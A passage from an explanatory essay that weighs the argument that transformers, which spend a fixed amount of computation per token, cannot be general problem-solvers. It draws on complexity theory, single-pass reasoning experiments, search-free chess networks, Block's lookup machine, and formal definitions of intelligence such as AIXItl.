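Jonathan Marcus's example is SHA-1 applied 500 times. For any fixed limit on the length of the text, this is a finite function, so a large enough network can compute it. One way is to build a layer for each of the 40,000 rounds. Another is a shallow lookup table, but SHA-1 produces 160 bits, so a table for hashing just one output again would need 2^160 entries, or about 10^48. Fixing the count at 500 therefore doesn't establish a limit on what transformers in general can do. The difficulty comes from letting the number of repetitions grow, since there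 is no known shortcut and a network with a fixed depth would presumably have too few layers at some point.

Training a network to compute SHA-1 would be a problem in any case, because a small mistake inside the algorithm changes the output completely. A network that had learned most of the algorithm would score no better than one that had learned nothing. Training relies on small improvements that raise the score, and there would be hardly any here.

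### What does a bigger model cost?

Developers can respond to all these results by building a bigger model. If 96 layers are too few, they can use 200. For any given number of swaps or hashes, some network is large enough, and no theorem in this field rules this out.

The fixed-time argument, however, is that no single network handles every case. Both claims can be true, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that a particular problem is beyond transformers, but it does not remove the general limit.

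How much larger the network must be depends on how fast the necessary depth grows. With the tree method for cups, each additional layer doubles the number of swaps a network can track, so a few extra layers let it track many more. Repeated hashing requires far more layers. Suppose that one layer is enough for each round of SHA-1. A network of GPT-3's width would then need 40,000 layers and about 72 trillion parameters for 500 repetitions, and both figures would double for 1,000. A narrower network would need fewer parameters, but its depth would still double with the number of repetitions.

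Someone also has to build and train the larger network before the harder question comes up. Once running, it uses all of its layers even for the easiest token. An ordinary program avoids both problems by repeating the same few instructions as many times as necessary.

### Sikka and Sikka on tasks that cost more than O(N²·d)

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the total amount of computation instead of depth. They say that producing one token takes O(N²·d) operations, where N is the length of the prompt and d is the length of the model's internal vectors. They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, cannot correctly carry out any task that requires more computation than this.

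Sikka and Sikka's first example asks for every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. There are n^k such strings, which exceeds N²·d as k grows. With two tokens and k = 20, there are about a million strings, or 21 million tokens of text. But the bound applies to a single token, and the model runs a new forward pass for each one. Each pass only has to find the next symbol, much like counting upwards in binary. The full list would fill the context window and might cost too much to generate, but the computation needed for each token is not an obstacle. Sikka and Sikka say the model cannot even work out how many strings there are, but that only requires calculating 2^20, or 1,048,576, not listing the strings.

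Even within a single pass, the N²·d bound is a poor estimate of the computation. They measured about 109 billion operations when Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3.2 billion parameters, processed a 17-token prompt. That is almost exactly two operations per parameter for each token, as Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts. For the same prompt, N²·d is less than a million. The N² term also describes a pass over the whole prompt, whereas comparing one new token with the earlier ones takes only about N·d operations per layer.

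The second example, matrix multiplication, stays within the bound if the prompt contains the matrices. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ multiplications required. For 100 × 100 matrices, N² is at least 400 million, while the task requires one million multiplications.

Sikka and Sikka also state a theorem that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Their proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². The reasoning is sound for a fixed network that must answer with one token, because a pass of roughly N² operations cannot decide every problem that takes N³ steps. But the hierarchy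 theorem only guarantees that such problems exist, not that matrix multiplication or any other task on their list is one of them. The argument also does not carry over to an answer of many tokens. The claim is hard to test as well, because they count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination.

From the same bound they infer that one agent cannot check another's work, because checking generally takes at least as much computation as solving. This is false for matrix multiplication. To check whether A × B = C, one can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. For 100 × 100 matrices, that takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and each trial catches a wrong product at least half the time. Twenty trials will all miss the error less than once in a million times. Their main example of checking is the travelling salesman problem with 20 cities,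 where they require the checker to compare every route without any shortcut, which would be hard even for an ordinary computer.

The paper does consider reasoning models, but it describes its view of them as an intuition that has not yet been analysed rigorously. One of its two reasons for thinking that writing more tokens would not help is that each token still gets the same limited amount of computation, and a single step of the reasoning may need more. But a model can often split such a step into smaller ones. By the paper's own count, a model that writes N tokens has done about N³·d operations, which already removes the theorem's n³ barrier.

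Their other reason is that many tasks require far more tokens than a model may write. This is true of some tasks. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which they mention, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,023 moves for ten discs and over a billion for thirty. No current model could write out a billion moves in one answer, even though each move is easy to work out.

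## How much can models do in a single pass in practice?

Trained transformers lose track of the cups long before their fixed depth would make them fail, so theorems about depth are a poor guide to what a trained model can answer in a single pass. Researchers test this by asking a model questions and requiring it to answer without writing anything first.

Many current models reason by default, so testing what they can do in a single pass means preventing that reasoning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to "none". In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 an empty block where its reasoning would normally go. A looser method is to limit the length of the reply. With a limit of 32 tokens, the models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) answered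 68 to 95 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU and ARC, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Thirty-two tokens can take 32 passes, as the paper acknowledges, and they leave room for a short calculation. Many exam questions also mainly test recall, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how many steps a model can take in one pass.

### Questions that take more than one step

Brauer and colleagues used questions with a known intermediate result. They mainly tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models not trained to write long chains of thought.

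The simplest questions require one fact and an addition, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Others require the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). In a two-hop question, the model needs the first fact to look up the second. To give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, it must first identify the capital, Chandigarh. Systems of equations require no outside facts, but each number depends on the one before. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, finding 3da − 79 requires computing 102, then 81, then 243, then 164.

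The team asked each question with and without filler between the question and the answer. Filler is a meaningless sequence, such as a row of dots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | DeepSeek V3, plain | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, plain | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
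| Two-hop, last letter | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Even without filler, both models often complete several steps in one pass, but not reliably. To see where they fail, Brauer and colleagues converted the lists of numbers inside the network into tokens, as if they were the final layer's output. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum after a row of dots, both atomic numbers usually appeared among these tokens but their sum did not, so the step that usually failed was the addition.

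Models fail in a similar way on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this finding to Press and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models can know both facts separately and still fail the combined question. Asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model may identify Stevie Wonder in its early layers but not use that result in later ones. Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by copying the internal result from a later layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers. This suggests that the model often finds the first fact too late, after the layers that could have looked up the second.

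Smaller models have trouble even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about the birth year of one of the people in those statements. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. Recurrent-style and hybrid designs were not reliable either. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), models had to follow the rules of a simple machine from one state to the next. Their performance fell sharply when a prompt contained two actions instead of one, and largely recovered when they could write down the intermediate state.

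### Repeating the question and adding dots

Some failures come from the order of the prompt rather than the number of steps. If a list comes before a question, the network processes the list without information about the question, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the whole prompt twice, so that the second copy of the list could draw on the question. Across seven models and ten test settings, this significantly improved 47 of 70 results and worsened none. The largest gain they describe came from asking for the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21 to 97 per cent. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to restate the question themselves.

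Filler has improved results in some tests but not in others. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common question-answering and mathematics tests, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Leviathan and colleagues added dots to check whether their gains came from longer prompts alone, and saw no improvement. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that newer models did benefit. Brauer and colleagues cite his result for Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions, where counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

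Newer models are only part of the explanation, because both experiments with dots included DeepSeek V3. Leviathan and colleagues used different tests, and their prompt told the model that the dots were irrelevant and to ignore them. Brauer and colleagues began their prompt with five worked examples that contained filler. The difference in tests or in prompts could matter. The benefit also varies between models of similar size. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43 to 47 per cent on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

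A row of dots can help a model with arithmetic because each dot has its own position and its own run through all the layers, where it can draw on the question. The model can then use the results when it produces the answer. Brauer and colleagues confirmed that the dots hold useful results by swapping their stored keys and values between pairs of equation problems. The swap changed the answer about 35 per cent of the time, and in about 6 per cent of cases the model gave the other problem's answer exactly.

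Like padding, dots add parallel work but no serial depth, so the improvement on equations from 31 to 61 per cent cannot come from a longer chain of computation. DeepSeek V3 already had enough layers to solve the extra problems but did not use them well without the dots. Measurements inside the network are consistent with this, since the intermediate numbers appear in the same order across the layers with or without dots, but are spread over more positions with them. When the model writes out a chain of thought, each number instead appears just before the model writes it.

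### How far ahead can a model plan in one pass?

Xu and colleagues used star-shaped maps so that they could set the exact number of steps in the task. Each map has several branches of equal length leading out from a centre, and the solver must name the first node on the way to a given target. Suppose one branch runs from the centre through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F. If the target is F, the answer is D. Nothing near the centre distinguishes A from D, so the solver has to trace the path back from F to E to D.

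A small transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained only on this task, managed branches of three steps. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, two more than the small transformer, though GPT-4o is enormously larger. Users cannot train GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so it was given only a few worked examples, and it reached seven. These figures are generous, because the maps came with five different numbers of branches, and a model passed a given length if it beat random guessing for any one of those numbers.

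Such low numbers come from the difficulty of discovering the method during training, not from the architecture. Models trained on five-step maps could solve maps of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass, after training on a mixture of short and long paths. Training on long paths alone rewards only a correct final answer, so a network that traces half the path gets no credit for it, much as with SHA-1. When the models could write out the path, they learned to solve twenty-step maps after only 20 training updates.

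### Chess without search

Chess is one of LeCun's examples of a problem that requires search, and the strongest chess programs do search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to play without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates took 50 milliseconds each, or about 24 years of computing time in total. The team then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

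The chess network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two ratings may not be comparable.

The program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times per turn, and plays the move with the best score, so it does not quite play chess in one pass. The runs don't depend on one another, so they add work but no serial depth. When its top five moves all looked certain to win, the program used Stockfish to choose among them, because otherwise it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. The team also trained small versions that name a move directly in a single pass. These solved 66 per cent of a set of chess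 puzzles, against 83 per cent for small versions that score every move, but most of the difference seems to arise because the versions that name a move directly had fewer training examples.

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a search with a network that proposes a move in one pass. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) explains that Leela's developers aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wanted to see how well a network could imitate a search program. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a 15-layer version of the network called BT4 plays at grandmaster level without search. It won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

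In 2023, Jonathan Marcus predicted that a language model that wrote only its moves would have no chance against the best human player. None of these results tests that directly. The networks are specialized for chess, and a player rated 2100 is far below the world's best. The one language model in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, was rated only 1755 against other programs. But networks with 15 or 16 layers now play at grandmaster level, so a limit on computation per move is a weak reason to believe a claim as strong as "no chance".

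### Looking ahead inside the network

A chess network that plays well without a search program might rely on rules of thumb, or it might do some of the looking ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier 15-layer version of Leela's network. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the starting position and outputs only the knight move, so its output doesn't show whether it also computed the rook move.

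The network has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so the team could interfere with one square at a time. They replaced a square's numbers with those from a slightly different position and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. In the tenth layer, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than most others. Interfering with it had an average effect equivalent to cutting a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. The team also trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of program on a network with random weights.

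Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that favour this result. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not, and many of these involve a sacrifice. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes several possible lines. It also found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. So a fixed stack of layers can learn to look a short way ahead without being programmed to, at least in a game where doing so is constantly useful.

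### Doing the computation in advance

Amortisation means spending computation once, during training, so that later answers are quick. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on 24 years of Stockfish computation, and it can now score a move in one pass. It solved 95.4 per cent of its test puzzles, though only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in training, so it did not simply memorise positions. Amortisation can therefore replace a good deal of search on new problems if they resemble those in training.

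A single pass does not fully replace search. In a tournament between programs, the network's rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish setting used to train it. By the usual rating formula, it would score about 8 or 9 points in 100 games against that setting. Leela's one-pass network was 566 points below the full engine with a modest search, which corresponds to about 4 points in 100 games. Ruoss and colleagues also found that adding layers to a small network, while keeping its number of parameters the same, stopped improving performance at about 16 layers.

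Chess is also a single game with fixed rules. An essay titled *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* argues that a system that relies on stored facts and rules of thumb needs more capacity as its tasks become more varied, while a general method for working out answers can stay the same size. A commenter replied that people rarely invent new methods either, and that applying methods learned from others covers most of the work that matters. That may well be true of much ordinary work, but large models still often fail to answer the two-hop questions in one pass, even though the facts and the operation needed to combine them are familiar.

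Byrnes's point that somebody has to do the search first also holds for chess. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong existing solution to learn from and is unlikely to do much better than that solution. Leela's network learned from tree searches that an earlier version of Leela had run, rather than from an outside engine.

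## Must a general problem-solver be able to think without a time limit?

The chess networks are not very far behind programs that can keep searching. According to the first premise of the fixed-time argument, however, a system that cannot keep searching is not a general problem-solver at all. Taken literally, this premise does not hold for people, the one example of a general problem-solver that nearly everyone accepts.

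### How many steps does a person have?

Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, responded to the argument by saying that a person with limited time also does only a constant amount of computation. The brain has a top speed, so someone who has an hour to work on a problem can take only a limited number of steps.

The speed of neurons gives an estimate of the number of steps. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while people can recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must recognise it in about a hundred sequential steps. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* calls this the hundred-step rule, and adds that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general. The brain makes up for the slowness of its neurons by having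 a great many of them. *Connectionist Models of Cognition* (Thomas and McClelland, 2022) traces neural-network models of the mind back to this observation that large networks of simple units can solve some complex tasks in few sequential steps.

A layer and a neuron's response are different units, so it means little that a hundred steps is close to the 96 layers of GPT-3. At the rule's rough speed of five milliseconds per step, a person has 200 steps in a second, 720,000 in an hour and about 500 billion in a life of 80 years. Anyone who works without a machine or a successor will fail at a problem whose shortest solution takes a longer chain of steps than a lifetime allows.

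Repeated hashing reaches this limit fairly soon. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to work through one round of SHA-1 on paper. Jonathan Marcus's example repeats the hash 500 times, which takes 40,000 rounds, so it would take the person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Repeating the hash 10,000 times would take a century. So for people too, any limit on the number of steps leaves some solvable problems out of reach. If that disqualified transformers from general intelligence, it would also disqualify people.

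However, Xu's reply still leaves a large difference between a person and a forward pass. A person has perhaps 500 billion steps and a forward pass has 96 layers, and the smaller limit already causes trouble on questions that people find easy. People can also choose to spend two seconds on one question and two years on another, while a pass uses the same number of layers for both.

Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that asking only whether a limit exists is unhelpful. The gap between finite and infinite, he writes, is "serenely insensitive to distinctions that we actually care about", such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. Small gaps, such as the one between n steps and 2n, are too sensitive, because they depend on technology and on how one counts. Aaronson prefers to ask whether the resources a method needs grow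 polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, and one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. Both numbers are finite, but only the first method is practical.

### Working on paper

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. In reply to the fixed-time argument, Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argued that people get around this limit by writing things down. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the school method takes 81 single-digit products. Hardly anyone can keep track of them mentally, but the calculation takes a few minutes on paper.

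Alan Turing built his theory of computation on this kind of work. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and *On Computable Numbers* describes one working with an unlimited supply of squared paper. This person can see only a limited number of squares at a time and has only a finite number of states of mind. Turing limited the states of mind because, if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person writes, where they look next and which state follows.

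Turing also considered what happens if the person takes a break. Before leaving, they can write a note that explains how to continue. The note replaces their state of mind, so when they return they need only the note and the paper. A transformer's chain of thought does a similar job between passes.

In Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper, each step is bounded, and the generality comes from unlimited paper and an unlimited number of steps. If a limit on the computation behind each written symbol ruled out general problem-solving, it would rule it out for that person and for every electronic computer, because a processor does a bounded amount of work in each clock cycle. The comparison doesn't prove that transformers can use their text as well as the person uses the paper, which is a separate mathematical question.

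Time still matters when a problem-solver has plenty of paper to write on. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that the mind has limited resources, so a theory of a mental ability should not require it to solve problems that take an unrealistic number of steps. One version allows only problems that can be solved in a polynomial number of steps. Van Rooij prefers a looser version, which lets the number of steps grow exponentially as long as that growth depends only on some feature of the problem that stays small in everyday life.

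For example, suppose that planning a day takes 2^k × n steps, where n is the number of errands and k is the number of conflicts between them. With ten conflicts, each errand takes about a thousand steps, so a long list is manageable. Forty conflicts raise that to about a trillion steps per errand, which makes even a short list infeasible. On van Rooij's view, a person could be good at planning without a general method for the hard cases, because real days contain few conflicts.

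If the thesis is right, people are intelligent without being able to work on every solvable problem until they solve it. People looking for the shortest route through a hundred cities settle for a fairly short one instead of thinking for billions of years. But both versions of the thesis allow the number of steps to grow with the size of the problem, so they give no reason to think that a constant number would be enough. They are also hypotheses about the human mind, and another kind of mind might have different limits.

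### Are human limits only accidents?

A defender of the first premise can answer that death, boredom and forgetfulness are irrelevant. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone's knowledge of a language makes possible, from performance, which is what they manage with limited memory and attention. Most people lose track of "The man the dog the boy owned bit shouted". With a pencil, they can work out that the boy owned the dog, the dog bit the man and the man shouted, because they already know the grammar and only needed more memory.

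Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn applied this distinction to thought in a 1988 critique of neural-network models of the mind. They called thought productive, meaning that a finite set of rules can generate an unlimited number of thoughts, because the rules can apply to their own results. Anyone who can think that Mary left can also think that John knows that Mary left, and that Bill doubts that John knows it. On their account, only limits on memory and time prevent people from thinking a thought with a million such layers.

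Fodor and Pylyshyn treated memory as separate from the mechanism because a Turing machine's tape can be made longer without changing the machine's rules. It therefore makes sense to ask what the same machine would do with more tape. In the networks they were criticising, adding memory meant adding units, which changed the connections and therefore the mechanism.

This suggests a test for transformers. Adding layers to a model produces what Fodor and Pylyshyn would call a new machine, whereas letting it write a longer chain of thought, or scratchpad, leaves its weights unchanged. So, as far as time is concerned, the idealisation is as justified for a model with a scratchpad as it is for a person with paper.

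Its claim is weaker for memory. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each of its 2,048 positions and has none for position 2,049, so lengthening its window requires changing the network. But a program outside the model could store the older text and bring parts of it back when the model outputs a request for them. The window could then stay the same size, much as Turing's human computer sees only a few squares at a time.

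In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block accepts that people probably have some unlimited capacities if one ignores enough interference, but he sees a difficulty with this idealisation. To describe such a capacity, a theorist must separate the mechanism that processes language from the memory it uses. In the brain, the two might be so entangled that it makes no sense to imagine unlimited memory alongside an unchanged mechanism. This is less of a problem for transformers, whose designers know which part is text and which is weights. If we grant the idealisation to people, for whom the separation is a guess, it would be odd to refuse it to a model with a scratchpad, since anyone can inspect the separation there.

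The idealisation also assumes that failures come from a shortage of resources. Someone who slips on the hundredth line of a calculation usually knows the method and can find the mistake by checking. But if a model makes more mistakes as its text gets longer, even with plenty of room left, the fault lies in what it has learned, and extra room will not help. Only measurements of long chains of thought can settle whether a model's failures come from a lack of room or from what it has learned.

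Whatever the answer, models and people have to be compared on the same terms. A single pass is roughly like a person's first glance, and a model that writes out its reasoning is like a person working with paper. Much of the fixed-time argument's appeal comes from comparing a single pass with everything a person could work out in an unlimited life.

Block also argues more bluntly that intelligence does not require unlimited endurance. He is discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considers the objection that a properly designed test would have no maximum length, and replies that few people could get through a test lasting ninety years and nobody could get through one lasting five hundred. People are intelligent anyway, so intelligence cannot require the ability to continue for any length of time.

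### A machine that only looks things up

If endurance is not necessary, perhaps a system with very little time per answer could still be intelligent. Block's paper contains the most extreme example, which philosophers now call Blockhead. He imagines programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. A machine stores these conversations as a tree. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine follows the matching branch from its current point in the tree and prints the reply stored there.

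Block's machine does no more work for a hard question than for an easy one. It would pass the hour-long test, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that behaving correctly is not enough for intelligence, and that the process behind the behaviour matters.

The tree would be impossibly large. Block takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 conversations. Even a table of every 100-token text, the length of a short paragraph, would have 50,000^100 or about 10^470 entries if there were 50,000 possible tokens at each position. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could store one entry, they would cover about one text in 10^459, so GPT-3 cannot be using a table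 of this kind in a single pass.

The machine's size doesn't matter to Block's argument, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. But his conclusion doesn't require processing to continue for as long as a problem takes, so it supports the fixed-time argument less than it may seem to. He objects to how elementary the machine's processing is, and admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would consist of. He also insists that Martians who behaved as people do would still be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

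Some critics do not accept the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. Savova and Peshkin (2007), in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, object that sensible replies depend on a changing natural and social environment, so nobody could fix them in advance. Block had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the programmers could imitate someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, has heard no news for twenty-five years, and who would still be intelligent.

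Other critics think Block was wrong to set aside the machine's size. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque imagines a room where someone who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sums. The person looks them up in Book A, which has a chapter for every possible first number, a section for every possible second number, and so on down to the twentieth, where the answer is printed. The book would need 10^200 entries, but the universe has only about 10^100 atoms. A shorter edition would not help either, because one with 10^20 answers would have only about a one in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

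Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures and a 100-entry table that gives the sum of any two digits. The first procedure looks up a pair of digits in the table. The second does this three times to add one digit to a three-digit number, the third repeats that twenty times to add up a column, and the fourth works through the ten columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. In total the person looks up 10 × 20 × 3, or 600, pairs of digits. Levesque argues that someone who memorised Book A would only be looking up sums, while someone who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even if nobody told them it was addition.

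Book A always takes twenty steps and Book B always takes 600, whatever the numbers are, so a time limit doesn't distinguish looking up an answer from working it out. Book B differs in that it is small enough to exist and its method carries over to longer numbers. For thirty-digit numbers, the fourth procedure would have to work through thirty columns instead of ten, with the same table of 100 entries, whereas Book A would have to be rewritten from the beginning with 10^600 entries.

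Stuart Shieber (2015) draws a similar conclusion about conversation from the laws of physics. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* describes his calculation of how much information a region of space-time can hold and transmit, which shows that a machine relying on memorised answers could pass a Turing test of a few seconds at most. Block mentions ways to save space, such as a smaller vocabulary or a few conversational tricks, and argues that these might be enough to imitate an ordinary, easily bored person. But he concedes that they would only postpone the explosion in the number of possible conversations.

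Aaronson instead concludes from the table that the theory of what is computable cannot show that a machine must fail the test. Even if two people needed 10^20 bits of conversation before one was convinced that the other is conscious, a table of all such conversations would be finite, though too large to fit into the observable universe. A sceptic would have to claim instead that any program that passed would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for that claim, and thinks there is little hope of proving it with present mathematics even if it is true. He also doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to arbitrarily long conversations, because the test compares machines with people, whose capacity for conversation is finite.

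Block discusses a proposal, which he credits to Daniel Dennett and bases on a remark by Newell and Simon, that a system is intelligent only if it can produce sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He objects that if the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because their minds may only delay it long enough to get by. If delaying it is enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might also qualify.

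The dilemma is a problem for a definition, but it matters less for understanding real systems. A compact system that handles a huge range of new questions cannot have stored most of the answers, so it must be working them out, and harder problems usually take longer chains of computation. This gives proponents a better argument for something like their first premise. It supports requiring that a general problem-solver be able to think longer about harder problems, but not that its thinking time have no upper limit.

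### Formal definitions and their time limits

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically, and they treat time in very different ways. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", published in 2007, is the best-known of these definitions. It considers an agent, called π, that receives observations and rewards from an environment, called μ, and responds with actions. Its intelligence is

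Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

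The formula has no term for thinking time. An agent that answered instantly from a gigantic table, as Block's machine does, would score as well as one that reasoned its way to the same actions. The formula also makes intelligence a matter of degree. An agent with a fixed number of steps per action would lose reward in environments that require computing long chains of hashes, but its reward elsewhere would be unaffected. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, would need infinite computation, so every agent that anyone could build scores lower, including those with no preset time limit.

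Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle, with both limits chosen in advance. A cycle is one exchange of observation and action. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will bring. AIXItl uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these guaranteed estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits.

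One cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With programs of l = 100 bits and t = 1 million steps each, that is about 10^36 steps for a single action, too many to run in practice. But the number is fixed before the agent meets its first problem and doesn't rise for harder ones. A program can continue its work from one cycle to the next, so the limit applies to each action, not to the whole train of thought.

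In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better in the same environment. A program's speed matters because the environment can change while it computes. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine that has to choose a bin for each letter before a deadline. Suppose that letters arrive once a second, that one program needs half a second and is right 90 per cent of the time, and that another needs three seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time. The slower program is more accurate, but most letters will pass before it decides, so the faster one is better for this machine.

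Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard for cases where the exact optimum is too hard to find. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, in all sufficiently difficult environments, it does as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. As with Aaronson's distinction, a constant-factor difference in speed doesn't matter.

| Account | Limit on computation | Does the first premise contradict it? |
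|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None | No, but the definition does not require any thinking time |
| AIXItl | About t × 2^l steps per action | Yes, if AIXItl counts as a general problem-solver and "output" means an action |
| Bounded optimality | The speed and memory of a given machine | Yes, if the best program for a machine counts as intelligent |

Requiring unlimited thinking time conflicts most clearly with bounded optimality, since the best program for a machine with a tight deadline may be one that never takes more than a fixed number of steps. A proponent of the requirement can fairly object that bounded optimality defines good use of available resources, and that a thermostat might satisfy it. To count as general, the program would also have to do well in a wide range of environments. But the definition doesn't require unlimited thinking time for a wide range of environments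 either. A person who faces many kinds of situations under time pressure also has to stop thinking at some point and act.

A proponent could also object that for any choice of t and l, a version of AIXItl with higher limits will solve more problems. That is true, but people would also solve more problems if they had longer lives or faster brains. If people are to count as general problem-solvers, the first premise has to be weakened to say that a general problem-solver can spend more steps on a harder problem without being rebuilt, up to a limit roughly as high as a person's. A single forward pass still fails that condition, but a model that writes before it answers might meet it, depending on how well it can use what it has written.

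## Does writing out intermediate steps remove the limit?

Writing out intermediate steps gives a transformer extra passes before it answers, but these help only if each pass can retrieve what it needs from the text so far and advance the computation. Theorists have proved that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any computation this way, but their proofs idealise the transformer. Several papers from 2026 reach less favourable results for models with more realistic precision, context windows or training.

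### How text can serve as memory

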